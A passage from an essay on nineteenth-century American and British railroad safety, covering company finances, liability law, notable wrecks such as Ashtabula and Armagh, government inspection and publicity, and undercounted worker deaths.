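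Haste depended more on how the builders were paid. The history blog Notes From The Frontier quotes Robert Reed, who wrote a book on train wrecks, on the incentives in federal aid. The government gave a company land and loans only as it completed track, so the aid rewarded speed and length over quality. Insiders who owned a construction company, as at the Union Pacific, had a similar incentive, since they profited from every dollar they saved on bridges or ballast.

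More capital would not have removed that incentive. This matters for the comparison with AI because an industry with plenty of money can still build in a hurry. Outside inspection could help. On the Pacific lines, federal commissioners had to approve each stretch of track before the government released its bonds.

However, land grants can't have been the main cause of the early wrecks. Savage dates public alarm to 1853, when a series of accidents killed 234 people. Before then, no single wreck had killed more than six. The worst accidents of the next fifteen years included Norwalk in Connecticut, Camp Hill in Pennsylvania and Angola in New York, all in states with no federal land to grant. At Norwalk, the train ran through an open drawbridge, which could have happened on a carefully built line. Land-grant lines were also a small share of the network.

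Financial distress could make even a well-built line dangerous. A company close to failure can put off replacing rails and bridge timbers, and for a while nobody outside will notice. Savage explains why shareholders may gain from this. Suppose a $100,000 repair would prevent a 5 percent chance of a $3 million wreck. The expected loss is $150,000, so a healthy company should make the repair. But if the shareholders' stake in a failing company is worth only $500,000, they can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is $25,000, so skipping the repair looks worthwhile to them. The rest of the loss falls on the company's creditors and on the victims.

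One objection to this argument is that other companies often buy bankrupt railroads, and they will pay less for a line in bad repair or one that faces claims from accident victims. Owners who expect to sell therefore have a reason to look after the track. Savage accepts this logic but finds that it did not stop several American railroads from neglecting maintenance in the 1960s.

### Ashtabula and Chatsworth

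Two of the century's worst American train wrecks happened to very different companies. On 29 December 1876, an iron bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under the Pacific Express during a snowstorm. The official death toll was 92, but the Federal Railroad Administration gives 86, and US Deadly Events' *1876 — Dec 29, Bridge Fails under Train Pacific Express, Fire, Ashtabula, OH* records early counts between 87 and 200.

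The bridge belonged to the Lake Shore and Michigan Southern, part of the Vanderbilt family's route between New York and Chicago. Its single 159-foot span carried two tracks about 70 feet above a creek. According to a press report in Engineering Tragedy's *Newspaper Accounts*, it had replaced a long wooden trestle about ten years earlier "as the road was improved". Aldrich's account would lead one to expect this kind of improvement from a growing railroad, but the replacement bridge collapsed.

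The bridge's design came from the railroad's president, Amasa Stone. Griggs, in *Ashtabula Bridge Failure*, explains that Stone had bought the patent rights to a bridge invented by his brother-in-law, William Howe, which originally combined a wooden frame with upright iron rods. Stone had built many of these bridges successfully, but at Ashtabula he made the whole structure of iron. Engineering Tragedy, a website about the disaster, adds that better designs for iron bridges already existed and that the beams came from a rolling mill belonging to Stone's brother.

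Investigators for the Ohio legislature concluded that inspection could have found every weakness in the bridge in time. Stone's family may have profited from the choice of design and supplier. That would be a conflict of interest rather than a shortage of capital, and a richer company with the same president would probably have built the same bridge.

The wreck near Chatsworth, Illinois, better fits the story of a poor railroad. Just before midnight on 10 August 1887, an excursion train carrying about 700 people to Niagara Falls reached a small timber bridge that was on fire. The first of its two engines got across, but the bridge gave way under the second. The wooden coaches drove into one another, while the heavier sleeping cars at the back stayed on the track. US Deadly Events' *1887 — August 10, Fire, Trestle Failure, Train Wreck, near Chatsworth, IL* compares more than twenty published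 death tolls and concludes that 79 to 85 people died, while the company counted 79 deaths.

The bridge was only fifteen feet long and six feet high. Murphy (2010), a newspaper article on the wreck, reprints a report of the inquest. The official in charge of the company's bridges swore there that workers had repaired the bridge fourteen months earlier and that it was in good condition. On the day of the wreck, a crew had burned weeds beside the track so that sparks from engines could not start a bigger fire, and the crew's fire probably spread to the bridge. The coroner's jury blamed the foreman, Timothy Coughlin, for leaving fires burning and failing to inspect the line regularly. It also criticised the company for not patrolling the track all evening. Coughlin called the verdict unjust, and the company's president said that men had inspected the bridge on the afternoon of the wreck.

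The company, the Toledo, Peoria and Western, had a history of financial trouble. The Newberry Library's *Series 8 T3&4*, a guide to the company's records, traces the railroad to the reorganisation of an earlier one in 1880, when the Wabash system leased the line. A new company took over in 1887, the year of the wreck. A newspaper report from two weeks after the accident, reprinted by US Deadly Events, put the possible claims at about $1 million. The railroad was earning little and could raise perhaps $300,000, so it might go into receivership if the victims and their families did not settle. Its owners were therefore close to the position in Savage's theory, where a disaster costs more than the company can pay.

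A stone culvert would not have burned, and a patrol might have stopped the train, but both cost money, which is some evidence that poverty contributed. It is weaker evidence that the company was neglecting its track, given the recent repairs. A crew on a prosperous railroad could also have left a weed fire burning. The two wrecks killed similar numbers of people, even though one company was rich and the other poor. Both are famous because so many people died, so they can't show whether poor railroads had more accidents in general.

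### Whether poorer railroads had more accidents

The best-known statistical test is the economist Devra Golbe's 1983 study of ninety of the larger American railroads between 1963 and 1967. According to Savage, she compared each company's derailments and collisions with its net income, dividing both by how much freight it moved and how far. Companies losing money had accident rates two-thirds higher than profitable ones. Among the companies losing money, those with larger losses had more accidents.

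Many railroads in the East and Midwest were failing in the 1960s, and Savage finds considerable evidence that they put off track maintenance. Track decays slowly, so managers could show the savings in their accounts long before customers noticed the damage. Deaths per employee-hour rose by about 16 percent between 1960 and 1970, after falling for decades.

Golbe's comparison cannot prove that losses caused the accidents. Wrecks are expensive, so some companies may have lost money partly because they had more of them. A railroad with little traffic could also have old track, poor earnings and many accidents for reasons that long predated its losses. Dividing both measures by the same freight figure also makes a given loss and a given number of accidents both look larger when traffic is low.

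After Congress relaxed its control of railroad rates and services in 1980, the industry's profits recovered and its safety improved. Accidents on the major freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013. In a study described by the Mercatus Center, a research institute that generally favours deregulation, its fellows Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin attribute most of the improvement to partial economic deregulation, which restored companies' incentives to maintain their track and equipment. They find that safety regulation also helped, but mostly before 1980.

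Accident rates fell partly because railroads were doing much less switching in yards and sidings, where most collisions and derailments happen, as Savage points out. Switching fell from about 30 percent of all train miles in the mid-1970s to 13 percent two decades later. Accident rates fell much faster than switching did, however, so better maintenance may also explain part of the decline.

Profitable companies sometimes cut back on safety too. In the mid-1990s the Union Pacific bought two other railroads and grew by 80 percent. To recover some of the cost and show shareholders that the purchases had paid off, it employed fewer dispatchers and supervisors, and delays and accidents soon increased. The company was under pressure from investors but not close to bankruptcy. Research on other industries is also mixed, with some evidence that firms with more debt can be safer places to work. Heavy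 borrowing is therefore a poor substitute for low profits as a measure of danger.

These findings may not apply to the nineteenth century. The railroads in Golbe's study were letting old lines decay, while many early American companies had never built good ones. Her study also measured derailments and collisions, which would miss the many trainmen in the 1880s who were killed in other ways, between two cars or under a low bridge. Her test is hard to repeat for the earlier period because the Interstate Commerce Commission began collecting figures on collisions and derailments only in 1901, and companies had no general duty to report accidents until 1910.

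The depression of the 1890s provides a crude test of whether financial distress was the main danger to trainmen. Many railroads were in receivership by the middle of 1894, yet the death rate among trainmen was lower in 1895 than in 1889 or 1901. Traffic had fallen, and companies were fitting better equipment. Receivership may even have helped, since a receiver could stop paying interest to bondholders and spend the money on track. Trainmen's deaths rose again as business recovered, which suggests that their safety depended more on the number of trains running than on the company's finances.

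## Who paid for railroad deaths and injuries

Whether rich or poor, a railroad had little financial reason to protect its trainmen if their deaths cost it almost nothing. For most of the nineteenth century, American courts held railroads to a strict standard of care towards passengers but made it hard for injured workers to collect money from the company. Workers and their families bore most of the cost of accidents.

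### Farwell's hand

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Railroad at $2 a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. On 30 October 1837 his train ran off the track at Newton, Massachusetts, and a wheel crushed his right hand. He blamed a switchman named Whitcomb for leaving a switch in the wrong position. Employers generally had to pay for harm their employees carelessly caused, so Farwell sued the company.

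A stranger hurt by Whitcomb's mistake could have relied on that rule, but Chief Justice Shaw decided in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842) that another employee could not. Shaw reasoned that someone who takes a job for pay accepts its ordinary dangers, including the carelessness of other employees, and that the law presumes the pay allows for those dangers. He also thought denying such claims would prevent accidents, because workers could watch one another, report the careless ones, and leave if the company did nothing.

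Farwell's lawyers replied that an engineer cannot watch a switchman far down the track. Shaw answered that courts would struggle to draw a line between departments, and that the rule rested on the employment contract anyway. This answer weakens the claim that the rule would help prevent accidents, since workers who never see each other can't keep each other careful. Shaw also accepted that if one company had owned the track and another the trains, Farwell might have been able to sue the track company, although the accident would have been the same and he would have had no more power to prevent it.

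The decision was narrower than its later reputation suggests. Whitcomb had a good record, and Shaw gave no opinion on whether a company would be liable for a defective engine. But courts soon extended the rule to workers with very different jobs. In 1852, Justice Dewey applied it in *Gillshannon v. Stony Brook Railroad* to a labourer who worked on the track and had no part in running trains.

### The three defences

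By the late nineteenth century, an injured worker seeking compensation had to prove that the employer had caused the injury by failing to take due care, for example by providing unsafe equipment. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes three defences, any one of which still allowed the employer to escape liability. The fellow-servant rule, from Farwell's case, applied if another employee had caused the accident. Assumption of risk applied if the danger was normal for the job, or if the worker had known about it and accepted it. Contributory negligence applied if the worker had also been careless.

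Suppose an engine pushed a freight car back too fast and crushed a brakeman's hand between two link-and-pin couplers. The company could argue that the engineer was at fault, that the brakeman knew how dangerous the couplers were when he took the job, and that he put his hand in the wrong place. Any one of these defenses was enough to defeat the brakeman's claim, even if a safer coupler was already on sale.

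Some legal scholars, notably William Landes and Richard Posner, argue that these rules could in theory produce the right amount of safety. If an employer must pay for an injury whenever a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm, it has a reason to take the precaution, and the defences give workers a reason to be careful too. This assumes that workers know the risks and can afford to go to court. The legal historian Lawrence Friedman argued that the rules favoured industry over its victims. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, notes that Gary Schwartz found many exceptions to Friedman's account in California and New Hampshire.

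Expense and delay may have mattered as much as legal doctrine. Lawyers took 25 to 40 percent of what a worker won, a final decision could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the defendant. Most families settled, so the three defences mainly affected how much the company had to offer. Investigators in Minnesota found that 89 percent of fatal cases ended without a court decision. A Virginia coal company paid 34 of 80 injured miners even though its own lawyers thought it owed them nothing.

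### Passengers and people on the track

A passenger hurt in Farwell's derailment could have sued over the same switch. Shaw wrote that passenger carriers were "held to the strictest responsibility for care, vigilance and skill", both their own and their employees'. He reasoned that the carrier could best guard against the danger and charged a fare that paid for doing so. The carrier was also best placed to protect its engineers, but Shaw treated their wages as payment for taking the risk.

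Few of the people whom American railroads killed were passengers, as Savage's figures for 1890 show:

| Victims | Deaths in 1890 | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Trespassers | 2,964 | 47% |
| Employees | 2,451 | 39% |
| People at road crossings | 500 | 8% |
| Passengers | 286 | 5% |
| Others lawfully on or near the railroad | 128 | 2% |

Passengers were safer for other reasons too, so we can't tell from the table how much the law protected them. But railroads could evidently kill thousands of people a year while rarely harming passengers, to whom they owed the most care.

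Trespassers had the weakest claims. Savage, describing the modern law, says that courts treat a railroad track as sufficient warning of its own danger and rarely find the company negligent. The main exception is for young children, which began with a case about a child hurt playing on a railroad turntable. People at road crossings had stronger claims, because they had a right to be there and had no employment contract that a judge could read as accepting the risk, but they could still lose if they had been careless.

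At first, a victim's death could end the claim, because the common law in England and much of the United States gave the family no right to damages. A company could therefore owe more for a crushed hand than for a death. Parliament gave families that right in 1846, and every American state had done so by 1907. Some states capped the damages, including Minnesota at $5,000 and Illinois at $10,000.

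### What the families received

Aldrich reports that in surveys from around 1900, only about half of fatally injured workers' families recovered anything, and the average was about half a year's pay. In Fishback and Kantor's combined figures, which are similar, about 44.5 percent of families received nothing, and the average payment, counting those families, was 0.56 of a year's earnings. The worker's lost future wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings at the time of death, so the average family recovered roughly 3 to 6 percent of them. In one Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of families spent more because of the accident than the employer paid them.

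In the surveys of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor collected, the share of accidents blamed on employers ranged from almost zero to just under half. Under a rule based on fault, even a perfectly fair court would therefore have awarded many families nothing. But it would have awarded the others far more than they received. In three of the four samples with detailed figures, fewer than 1 percent of families received more than four years' earnings.

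Fishback and Kantor's surveys leave out railroad workers, who may have done better. The *Report of the Employers' Liability Commission of the State of Illinois* (1910) traced the families of 202 men who had died in skilled railroad jobs. Of these, 135 had settled out of court for an average of $1,457, and 10 had won an average of $2,078 in court. Another 25 had recovered nothing, and 34 still had suits pending. Payments averaged $1,077 across all 202 deaths. The average for 77 railroad labourers was $617.

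Aldrich estimates a much lower cost to the railroad, perhaps $200 for each worker killed before 1908. Both figures may be roughly right, because the Illinois cases came later and some of the deaths may have followed a change in federal law. The commission also obtained full records for only 614 of about 1,000 deaths in all industries, since many families had broken up or moved away, and the missing families were probably poorer. Still, the gap is wide enough that $200 is best treated as a low estimate.

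The Illinois commission calculated that only about 25 cents of each dollar employers spent on liability insurance reached victims. Most of the rest went to administration, profit and lawyers on both sides. Many railroads also ran hospital and insurance plans or found jobs for injured men.

### The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908

Congress first tried to change the liability rules for railroads in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck the law down. The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 applied to railroad workers in interstate commerce. It abolished the fellow-servant defence, which had protected companies when a co-worker caused the injury. A worker's own carelessness now reduced the damages instead of eliminating them. Until 1939, companies could still argue that the worker had assumed the risks of the job, except where the company had broken a safety law.

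Workers still had to prove that the railroad was at fault. Most other industries soon moved to workers' compensation, which paid fixed amounts for injuries at work regardless of who caused them. Railroad workers in interstate commerce stayed under the 1908 system, which Savage notes was still in force in the 1990s. According to Aldrich, a worker's death cost a railroad about $2,000 after the Act, ten times the earlier figure.

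### When a safety device was worth buying

The effect of that increase on a company's decisions can be written as a simple test. A safety device is profitable if

C < (p × L) + S

where C is the yearly cost of the device, including interest on its price, p is the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of an accident, L is the loss the company itself bears in an accident, and S is any yearly saving in running costs. For a whole fleet, p × L becomes the number of accidents prevented, multiplied by L. To find out whether the device is worthwhile for everyone, L has to include the victims' losses as well.

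The 310 coupling deaths of 1893 provide an example. At $200 each, they cost the railroads $62,000. At $2,000 each, they would have cost $620,000. American railroads had roughly a million freight cars at the time, so it is possible to work out how much they could have spent on each car, at 6 percent interest, if new couplers had prevented every one of these deaths:

| Loss counted for each death | Yearly loss from 310 deaths | Yearly loss per freight car | Spending per car that this would justify |
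|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (Aldrich, before 1908) | $62,000 | 6 cents | about $1 |
| $1,077 (Illinois, skilled railroad jobs) | $334,000 | 33 cents | about $6 |
| $2,000 (Aldrich, after 1908) | $620,000 | 62 cents | about $10 |
| $9,000 (about fifteen years' earnings) | $2.8 million | $2.79 | about $47 |

A dollar would not have bought a pair of heavy metal couplers. The table leaves out injuries, which were far more common than deaths, so the true sums were higher in every row. But the difference between the top and bottom rows shows how a device well worth buying for society could still lose money for the company. With L so low, the decision depended largely on S. Aldrich reports that railroads began fitting automatic couplers and air brakes to freight cars after 1888 partly because the equipment raised productivity.

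Railroads became more careful after 1908, as we would expect if the test is right. The Chicago and North Western started the first railroad "Safety First" programme in 1910. Railroads killed 3,382 employees that year, 2,576 in 1920 and 974 in 1930. Aldrich attributes much of the improvement to the higher cost of accidents.

But other changes came at the same time. Congress limited working hours in 1907 and required boiler inspections in 1911, and the government made large railroads adopt safety programmes in 1918. Much of the improvement came in the 1920s, more than a decade after the Act, when the death rate per hour worked fell by 37 percent. The rate of coupling deaths among trainmen had already fallen by more than half between 1889 and 1901, when railroads still paid little for them. Higher liability probably helped, but railroads could also become safer without it.

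### Whether wages already paid for the risk

Some evidence supports Shaw's assumption that dangerous jobs pay more. If they do, a railroad bears part of the cost of accidents in its wage bill, even if it never pays a widow anything. Making the work safer should then save the company money on wages, and L in the formula is much larger than $200.

*Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945* (Kim and Fishback, 1993) tested whether railroad workers earned more for riskier jobs. Fishback and Kantor report that between 1892 and 1909, jobs with a higher risk of death or injury did pay more. The extra pay implied a value of $30,000 to $36,000 for a worker's life in 1967 dollars. For example, if 1,000 men each received an extra $33 a year for an added 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that year, the employer would pay $33,000 in extra wages and,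 on average, one more man would die.

That is about as much as a railroad worker could expect to earn in a lifetime and, in the money of the time, close to the bottom row of the table. If every railroad could have saved this much in wages for each death it prevented, low compensation would not explain why safety equipment spread slowly.

A railroad that bought new couplers could not count on saving wages, though. Its cars also ran on other companies' lines, so much of the safety benefit would have gone to those companies' brakemen, and any wage savings to the companies themselves. The railroad's own workers would also have had to notice that their company had become safer and accept lower pay in return. The finding that dangerous jobs paid more than safe ones does not show that workers did this.

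The premium also varied greatly. In studies of male workers across industries, Fishback and Kantor found that higher wages covered 38 percent of the additional expected loss from accidents in Maine, 63 percent in Kansas and 220 percent in California. Kim and Fishback found that the railroad premiums shrank between 1892 and 1945 as unions and government intervention grew. Their data begin too late to show what trainmen earned for the risk in the 1870s and 1880s, when railroads were putting off replacing their couplers.

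Workers received any extra pay for dangerous work before an accident happened, so even generous extra pay protected a man's family only if he had saved it or bought insurance. Some men did, and the Federal Railroad Administration notes that railroad unions formed partly to support injured members and the families of those killed. Trespassers and people at crossings received no pay for the risk they faced.

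### Share prices after an accident

Investors might also have pushed railroads to be safer by selling the shares of companies that had accidents. *On the Stock Market's Reaction to Major Railroad Accidents* (Walker, Pukthuanthong and Barabanov, 2006) is an event study of 26 accidents on American and Canadian railroads between 1993 and 2003. After adjusting for market movements, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.48 percent over two days and 1.90 percent over three, but they recovered almost all of the loss within ten trading days.

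The two-day fall averaged 3.26 percent when hazardous materials spilled and 0.95 percent when they did not. It was also larger when more than 50 people were hurt. Walker and colleagues conclude that investors reacted largely to the legal claims they expected, although 26 accidents are too few to separate the causes with much confidence. For a railroad worth $10 billion, a fall of 1.48 percent is $148 million, more than the property damage in all 26 accidents combined. The quick recovery suggests that investors at first overestimated the cost.

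Share prices may not have reacted the same way in the 1880s. Railroads then owed little to injured workers and faced no cleanup bills comparable to those for a modern chemical spill. A passenger disaster such as Chatsworth was different, because the claims could bankrupt a company. But share prices react to surprises, and brakemen died so regularly that investors could treat their deaths as an ordinary running cost.

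## Accident inspection and public reporting before compulsory safety rules

Lawsuits and share prices gave railroads little reason to protect their workers. Before governments required particular safety devices, they inspected railways, investigated accidents, published their findings, and left companies to decide how to respond. In Britain and Massachusetts, this helped spread devices that protected passengers but did little for the men who coupled freight cars.

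### What British inspectors could do

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* provided for railway inspectors ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. It required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, a month's notice before opening a line. The Board could demand reports of accidents that injured people, and its inspectors could enter and examine any railway. Nobody could become an inspector within a year of being a director or officer of a railway company. The first inspector was Lieutenant-Colonel Sir Frederick Smith, an army engineer, according to the LMS Society, a railway history group.

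At first, an inspector could examine a dangerous new line but not stop it from opening. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1842* let the Board of Trade postpone an opening for up to a month at a time, as long as its inspector kept reporting that unfinished works or inadequate staffing would endanger the public. Companies also had to notify the Board within 48 hours of any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. Courts could not use the accident returns as evidence, so companies had less reason to withhold information from the Board.

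In 1858, an inspector told the Board of Trade that the line between Comber and Ballynahinch in Ireland was too incomplete to open safely. The Board could order a company to postpone opening, and a company that ignored the order owed £20 for each day it ran trains. The better lines of the late 1840s earned about £1,500 a mile each year. At that rate, a 100-mile railway would have taken in roughly £410 a day and could have afforded the fine. But the Board had to send a copy of the inspector's report with each order, so the directors could not later claim they hadn't been warned.

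The Board of Trade lost most of this power once a line opened. After an accident, an inspector questioned the crew and wrote a report on the causes, which the Board sent to the directors, as it did after an accident at Burnley in 1852. The directors did not have to act on it. As standards rose, the Board could require new lines to meet them, but older lines carried on as before.

Inspectors campaigned for more than a decade for continuous brakes, which work on the whole train at once instead of relying on guards to turn separate hand brakes. On 30 August 1877 the Board sent companies a circular that set out what a good brake should do and urged them to act together without further delay. Inspectors repeated the advice in reports on many hundreds of accidents. In June 1889 the MP Francis Channing told the House of Commons that 18 percent of the rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous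 brake and another 22 percent had one that fell short of the Board's conditions. In Scotland, he said, 40 percent had no continuous brake. The minister accepted his figures as practically correct, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

About 60 percent of English stock met the brake conditions after twelve years, though no law required it. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) describes how companies answered threats of legislation by promising to make improvements voluntarily. The companies had many representatives in Parliament, and most politicians of the time preferred limited government. The brake figures suggest that the promises were partly sincere, but a large minority of trains still lacked the protection that inspectors had been recommending.

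### The runaway carriages at Armagh

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland was one of the companies that had held back. The minister confirmed in Hansard that it used block signalling on only 23 of its 518 miles of line, and that none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's conditions. Under block signalling, a company divides its line into sections, and a signalman lets a train into a section only after hearing by telegraph that the previous train has left it. On the branch from Armagh to Newry, which had no block signalling, trains going the same way were separated only by time, so a train that stopped unexpectedly could be hit by the one behind.

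On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying Sunday school children and others left Armagh with 15 vehicles. The driver had expected 13 and had argued with the stationmaster about the extra two. The Board of Trade inspector's report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, describes what followed. The engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long climb. A company official riding on the engine decided to take the train on in two parts. The crew put stones under some of the wheels and uncoupled the rear ten vehicles, which then had only the hand brake in the last carriage to hold them.

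They rolled back for about a mile and a half and hit the next passenger train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. Its driver had slowed it from about 25 miles an hour to five. By the time the inspector wrote his report on 8 July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and the company had counted 260 injured.

The excursion train had a simple vacuum brake, which was continuous but not automatic. The driver applied it by sucking air out of a pipe that ran through all the carriages, so when the crew disconnected the pipe, air rushed in and the brakes on the rear carriages came off. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so they come on by themselves if the train breaks apart. The inspector concluded that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. With block signalling, the second train would still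 have been at the platform in Armagh, and he thought the results would have been much less serious.

The Armagh branch had opened in 1864, before the Board began to require block signalling on new lines, so the company needed no permission to keep operating the branch without it.

### The Act of 1889 and the missing coupling clause

The UK Parliament acted in a little over eleven weeks. Its *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, twelve years after the brake circular. The Act allowed the Board to order companies to adopt block signalling and interlocking on passenger lines and continuous automatic brakes on passenger trains, but did not itself require these measures. Interlocking connects the levers that work signals and points (the movable rails at a junction), so that a signalman cannot give a train a clear signal while the points are set against it. If a company disobeyed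 an order, the Board could apply to a special railway court to enforce it.

Some members of Parliament did not want officials to choose railway equipment. John Brunner, an industrialist and MP, argued that passengers and workers would be safer in the long run if Parliament put public pressure on railway managers but left the choice of devices to them (Hansard). The Act partly met this objection by setting requirements for brakes without naming a particular one. A brake had to act instantly, apply itself if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be durable. Lord Balfour, who introduced the bill in the Lords, said that several existing brakes met all five conditions. He presented the law as a way to put pressure on "backward" companies (Hansard).

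The Act also let companies borrow for the work at up to 5 percent, and the new debt could rank ahead of their existing debt. In the same debate, the Earl of Morley called this a very strong power and presumed that only extremely poor and small railways would use it. Lawmakers evidently thought that some companies had delayed because they were short of money. That explanation fits the Great Northern less well, since it was one of Ireland's four main railways. According to Hansard, the Board had still not issued its brake order to the company a year after the Act, though the company had promised the Board it would comply.

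The original bill would also have dealt with the danger to men who coupled goods wagons. The minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, dropped that part in July after what he called "very large and persistent opposition", as Hansard records. Another MP blamed private wagon owners more than the railway companies, and said the dropped clause was the one that had made the bill valuable to railway workers.

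Parliament passed no law specifically on the safety of railway workers between 1825 and 1893, according to Esbester, and it did not give the Board power to make rules for their protection until 1900. In 1899 alone, British railways reported 582 workers killed and 15,584 injured. Some officials who saw these figures still had doubts about stronger powers. Colonel Sir Francis Marindin, of the Board's railway department, told a royal commission in 1899 that such powers would take responsibility away from the companies, where it belonged. If a device failed after the Board had approved it, the company could blame the Board. But the companies had spent years keeping protections for workers out of the law, so they could hardly claim to have taken full responsibility for them.

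### Revere and the Massachusetts commission

Massachusetts set up a railroad commission in 1869, which Caputo describes as the first made up of experts. It could investigate and recommend, but it had no general power to make companies buy equipment. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who served on it for ten years, tried to make up for this with publicity. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), he explains that he used accident reports to promote four inventions: the Miller platform for passenger cars, the Westinghouse air brake, interlocking and electric signals.

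His best opportunity came on 26 August 1871. The Eastern Railroad's summer timetable had 152 trains a day, but that week it was running 192 to carry holiday crowds and people attending a military muster and two religious camp meetings. The railroad had a single track on 93 of its 115 miles and did not use the telegraph to direct trains. At Everett, near Boston, the rules required a train bound for a branch line to wait for a late train coming the other way before entering the branch, so it stood on the main line and blocked everything behind it. The regular switchman would have moved it out of the way, but he was off sick, and his replacement followed the rules.

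When the line cleared, a slow local train set off just ahead of the Portland express. The driver of the express had received a spoken warning about trains ahead as he left Boston, but thought it referred to a train that had since turned onto the branch. At Revere he was looking up through the mist for a signal on a mast when he noticed the dim lanterns on the back of the local train, about 800 feet away. His crew applied the hand brakes, which slowed the express from 25 to 30 miles an hour to about 10. Its engine drove deep into the local train's last carriage, which was full. Twenty-nine people died and 57 were injured.

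Adams thought that an air brake on the express or proper tail-lights on the local train should have prevented the collision. He also noticed that Everett needed a siding where trains could wait. Nobody had missed one because the regular switchman had used his good sense and always found somewhere to put the trains. A court could hold the company liable for negligence, but Caputo notes that investigators found it had broken no existing law.

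### How well publicity worked

The changes after Revere are the best evidence for Adams's method. Before the wreck, the Boston and Providence was the only Massachusetts railroad that had made real use of either the air brake or the Miller platform. *Novel Appliances*, a later chapter of Adams's book reprinted by Catskill Archive, lists 93 locomotives and 415 cars with train brakes a year after the wreck, 194 and 709 in 1873, and 313 locomotives and 997 cars in 1874. By 1877 the commissioners considered the brake generally adopted. Half of the passenger cars reported in 1873 had Miller's construction, and by 1878 the share was 94 percent.

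Over the seven years after Revere, Massachusetts railroads carried about 230 million passengers, and only two of them died from causes beyond their own control. A single bad accident would have greatly changed this impressive figure, and the period of few deaths ended with a serious wreck at Wollaston in 1878. Adams was also judging the results of his own work. The air brake was already widely used elsewhere in the country, so publicity probably sped up a change that had already begun, and Massachusetts companies might have bought the brake within a few years anyway.

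Courts also made public reporting more effective by holding railroads to a strict standard of care for passengers. Adams credited both public opinion and the law with making companies respond to disasters. A manager who read in an official report that an air brake would have saved 29 passengers could expect a jury to hear the same thing after the next collision. Freight line managers had much less to fear from the death of a brakeman.

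Managers gave several reasons for refusing to change. Some told Adams's commission that their own cars were stronger than Miller's and that hand brakes were better than the Westinghouse brake. Schwantes, in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System*, a study of American managers after the Civil War, finds that they defended their way of running trains as cheaper and more efficient than foreign methods. They said other systems were less flexible and would require costly new communications and dispatching offices. They also resented being told that their methods were flawed. The cost argument had some force on a line with four trains a day, but very little on the Eastern Railroad, which was running 192.

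Adams sympathized with the pressure on superintendents to save money, since their jobs depended on it. A long period without accidents made even a cautious superintendent careless.

Publicity could also draw attention to the wrong problem. In January 1878, about a year after the Ashtabula disaster, a wooden bridge at Tariffville, Connecticut, gave way under a train with two locomotives, killing 13 people. Newspapers assumed that the railroads had learned nothing and demanded a law against taking two engines across a bridge. Adams thought that the bridge was strong enough to carry both engines, but that the second had probably left the rails and smashed through the floor. If so, the remedy was a cheap guard to keep derailed wheels in line. In other cases, companies did nothing even though everyone understood the danger. Stoves set fire to the wreckage at Angola in 1867 and again at Ashtabula,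 where Adams believed the fire killed at least twice as many people as the fall. Companies kept heating their cars with stoves after both accidents.

Few other states had anyone like Adams. Caputo notes that the commissions that followed varied in their legal powers, and several focused more on rates than on accidents. By the mid-1880s some states had passed their own safety laws, but the requirements conflicted, which caused difficulty for railroads whose trains crossed state lines.

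### Common rules for running trains

The railroads also tried to regulate themselves. Schwantes's *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* describes a series of voluntary associations that published reports on common standards and then faded away without achieving much. Each company therefore had its own operating rules. This became dangerous in the late 1870s and 1880s, when companies began to share tracks and equipment and crews could be running among trains that followed different rules.

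In the mid-1880s the Pennsylvania Railroad worked through the General Time Convention, an existing industry body, to persuade and pressure other companies to accept rules based on its own. Railroads across the country adopted these rules during the 1890s, although no law required them to.

That success seems to conflict with Schwantes's other finding, that American managers failed to improve safety until governments regulated them directly. Cost may explain the difference. A new rulebook is cheap, and it becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it, especially when they share a line. Block signals need equipment and signalmen along the whole route, and a company that installs them gains little when its neighbours do the same. The Pennsylvania was also large enough to make cooperation worthwhile for smaller companies, which Adams's commission could not do.

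### Deaths missing from the early counts

Adams and the newspapers wrote about wrecks, but most railroad workers who died on the job did not die in one. No national count showed this until the Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident figures in 1889–90.

Readers who relied on the *Railroad Gazette*, a trade journal, could have missed many railroad deaths. Its list, as reprinted by the Federal Railroad Administration, gives 5,623 deaths on American railroads in the ten years from 1883 to 1892, but the official figures that Savage uses add up to 6,329 in 1890 alone. The journal almost certainly counted only deaths from collisions, derailments and other train accidents. The agency's list of 569 worker deaths in 1890 seems to have the same limits, since it has no category for workers crushed between cars.

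| Deaths in 1890 | Lists of train accidents | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad workers | 569 | 2,451 |
| Everyone | 806 | 6,329 |

The lists may not cover the same twelve months as the official figures, but that could not explain a gap this wide. If the lists are roughly complete for wrecks, more than three-quarters of the workers who died in 1890 did not die in wrecks. Injuries appear to follow the same pattern. The *Gazette* counted 2,407 people injured in 1892, while coupling accidents alone injured 8,753 trainmen in 1893.

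The campaign for safer equipment began before the new statistics, but they gave its supporters figures they could not have cited earlier. When the trade magazine *Railway Age* reported the passage of the Safety Appliance Act in 1893, it wrote that coupling killed or injured over 7,000 people a year. That number could not have come from the *Gazette*, whose count of all deaths and injuries stayed below 4,000 in each of its ten years.

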